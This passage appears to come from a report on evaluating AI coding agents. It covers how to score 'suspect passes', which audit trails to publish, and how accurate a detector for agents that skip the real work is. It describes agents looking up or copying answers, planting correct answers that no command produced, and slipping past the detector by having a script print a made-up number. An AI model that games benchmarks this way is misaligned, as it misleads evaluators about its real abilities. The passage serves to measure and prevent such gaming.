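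The second check seems reliable within its limits. People read all 63 transcripts in which it had flagged Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol for not doing the work on Agents' Last Exam, and they agreed every time. When the researchers planted correct answers that no command had produced, it detected 36 of 38. It detected only 2 of 45 when a script had written the planted answer, so an agent can evade it by writing a program that prints a made-up number.

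### How to count suspect passes

After a review, an evaluator has to decide how to score the suspect passes. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *P* the number of passes and *k* the number of suspect passes. Counting the suspect passes as failures gives a score of (P − k) / N. Excluding their tasks gives (P − k) / (N − k). If the evaluator reruns those tasks with the leak closed and a share *q* of them pass, the score is (P − k + qk) / N.

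Two hypothetical agents each attempt 500 tasks. Agent A passes 400, of which 100 are suspect, and 70 of those 100 pass again when rerun. Agent B passes 370, of which 20 are suspect, and 12 of those 20 pass again when rerun.

| Treatment of suspect passes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Count them as failures | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Exclude them | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| Rerun them | 74.0% | 72.4% |

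Agent A leads by 6 points or trails by 10, depending on the rule for scoring tasks whose answers were looked up. Excluding those tasks gives nearly the same result as rerunning them, but only because agent A's pass rate on the reruns (70%) is close to its rate on its other tasks (75%). Agents are more likely to look up answers to tasks they find hard, and excluding those tasks would then inflate their pass rates.

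How to treat a suspect pass depends on why it is suspect. If an agent copied a fix, the run doesn't show whether it could have written one, so rerunning the task makes sense. If its patch was wrong, the agent had a fair attempt and failed. TestJack refuted 219 of 751 passes in 1,462 SWE-Bench Pro runs. Counting those as failures gives a pass rate of 36.4%, while excluding them would give 42.8% by ignoring failed attempts.

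CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules if such runs are rare, and having the scoring system mark them as failures if they are common. Marking them as failures gives models no reward for ignoring the instructions, but it also fails any passing run that the reviewing model flags by mistake. Evaluators who use this approach should have people check the flags first.

Leaving results out can mislead in other ways. Baek and colleagues excluded a safety question when the agent never reached the step it concerned, since an agent that sends no email can't leak anything by email. But an agent that often breaks down early could look very safe on the few questions left, so they also tracked how many questions they excluded.

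### What a score report should contain

Readers can't choose between these treatments if a company publishes only one number. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the evaluators did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a score for that part.

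Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so other evaluators can't calculate a score that excludes the tasks it considered broken. Ganhotra would apply the same standard of disclosure to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE without describing the tasks or how anyone had checked them.

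A report on agent A that combined Ganhotra's proposal with the checks in this section might look like this. The figures are again invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access rules | Open run: full web access. Sealed run: no later project history, no network while the agent works |
| Share of runs graded | 496 of 500; four harness crashes, counted as failures |
| Grader version | 2.1.0, with no regrading of older runs |
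| Open and sealed scores | 80.0% open, 73.4% sealed |
| Score on a cleaned subset | 77.0% sealed, on 430 tasks that passed an audit |
| Suspected retrieval | 100 passes in the open run, kept in the open score; 60.0% if all count as failures |
| Accuracy of the review | People confirmed 41 of 50 flags and found one violation in 50 unflagged passes |

An evaluation report should state the access rules because evaluators often assume that others use the same ones. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they did not. Public transcripts also let outsiders measure how much the leak in SWE-bench's Git history had affected its leaderboard, after users discovered the leak.

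Published transcripts and reference solutions can end up in training data or in a later agent's web search results. CAISI suggests releasing solutions only on request. An evaluator with a private benchmark can publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks, or at least describe the run settings and how it reviewed the runs.
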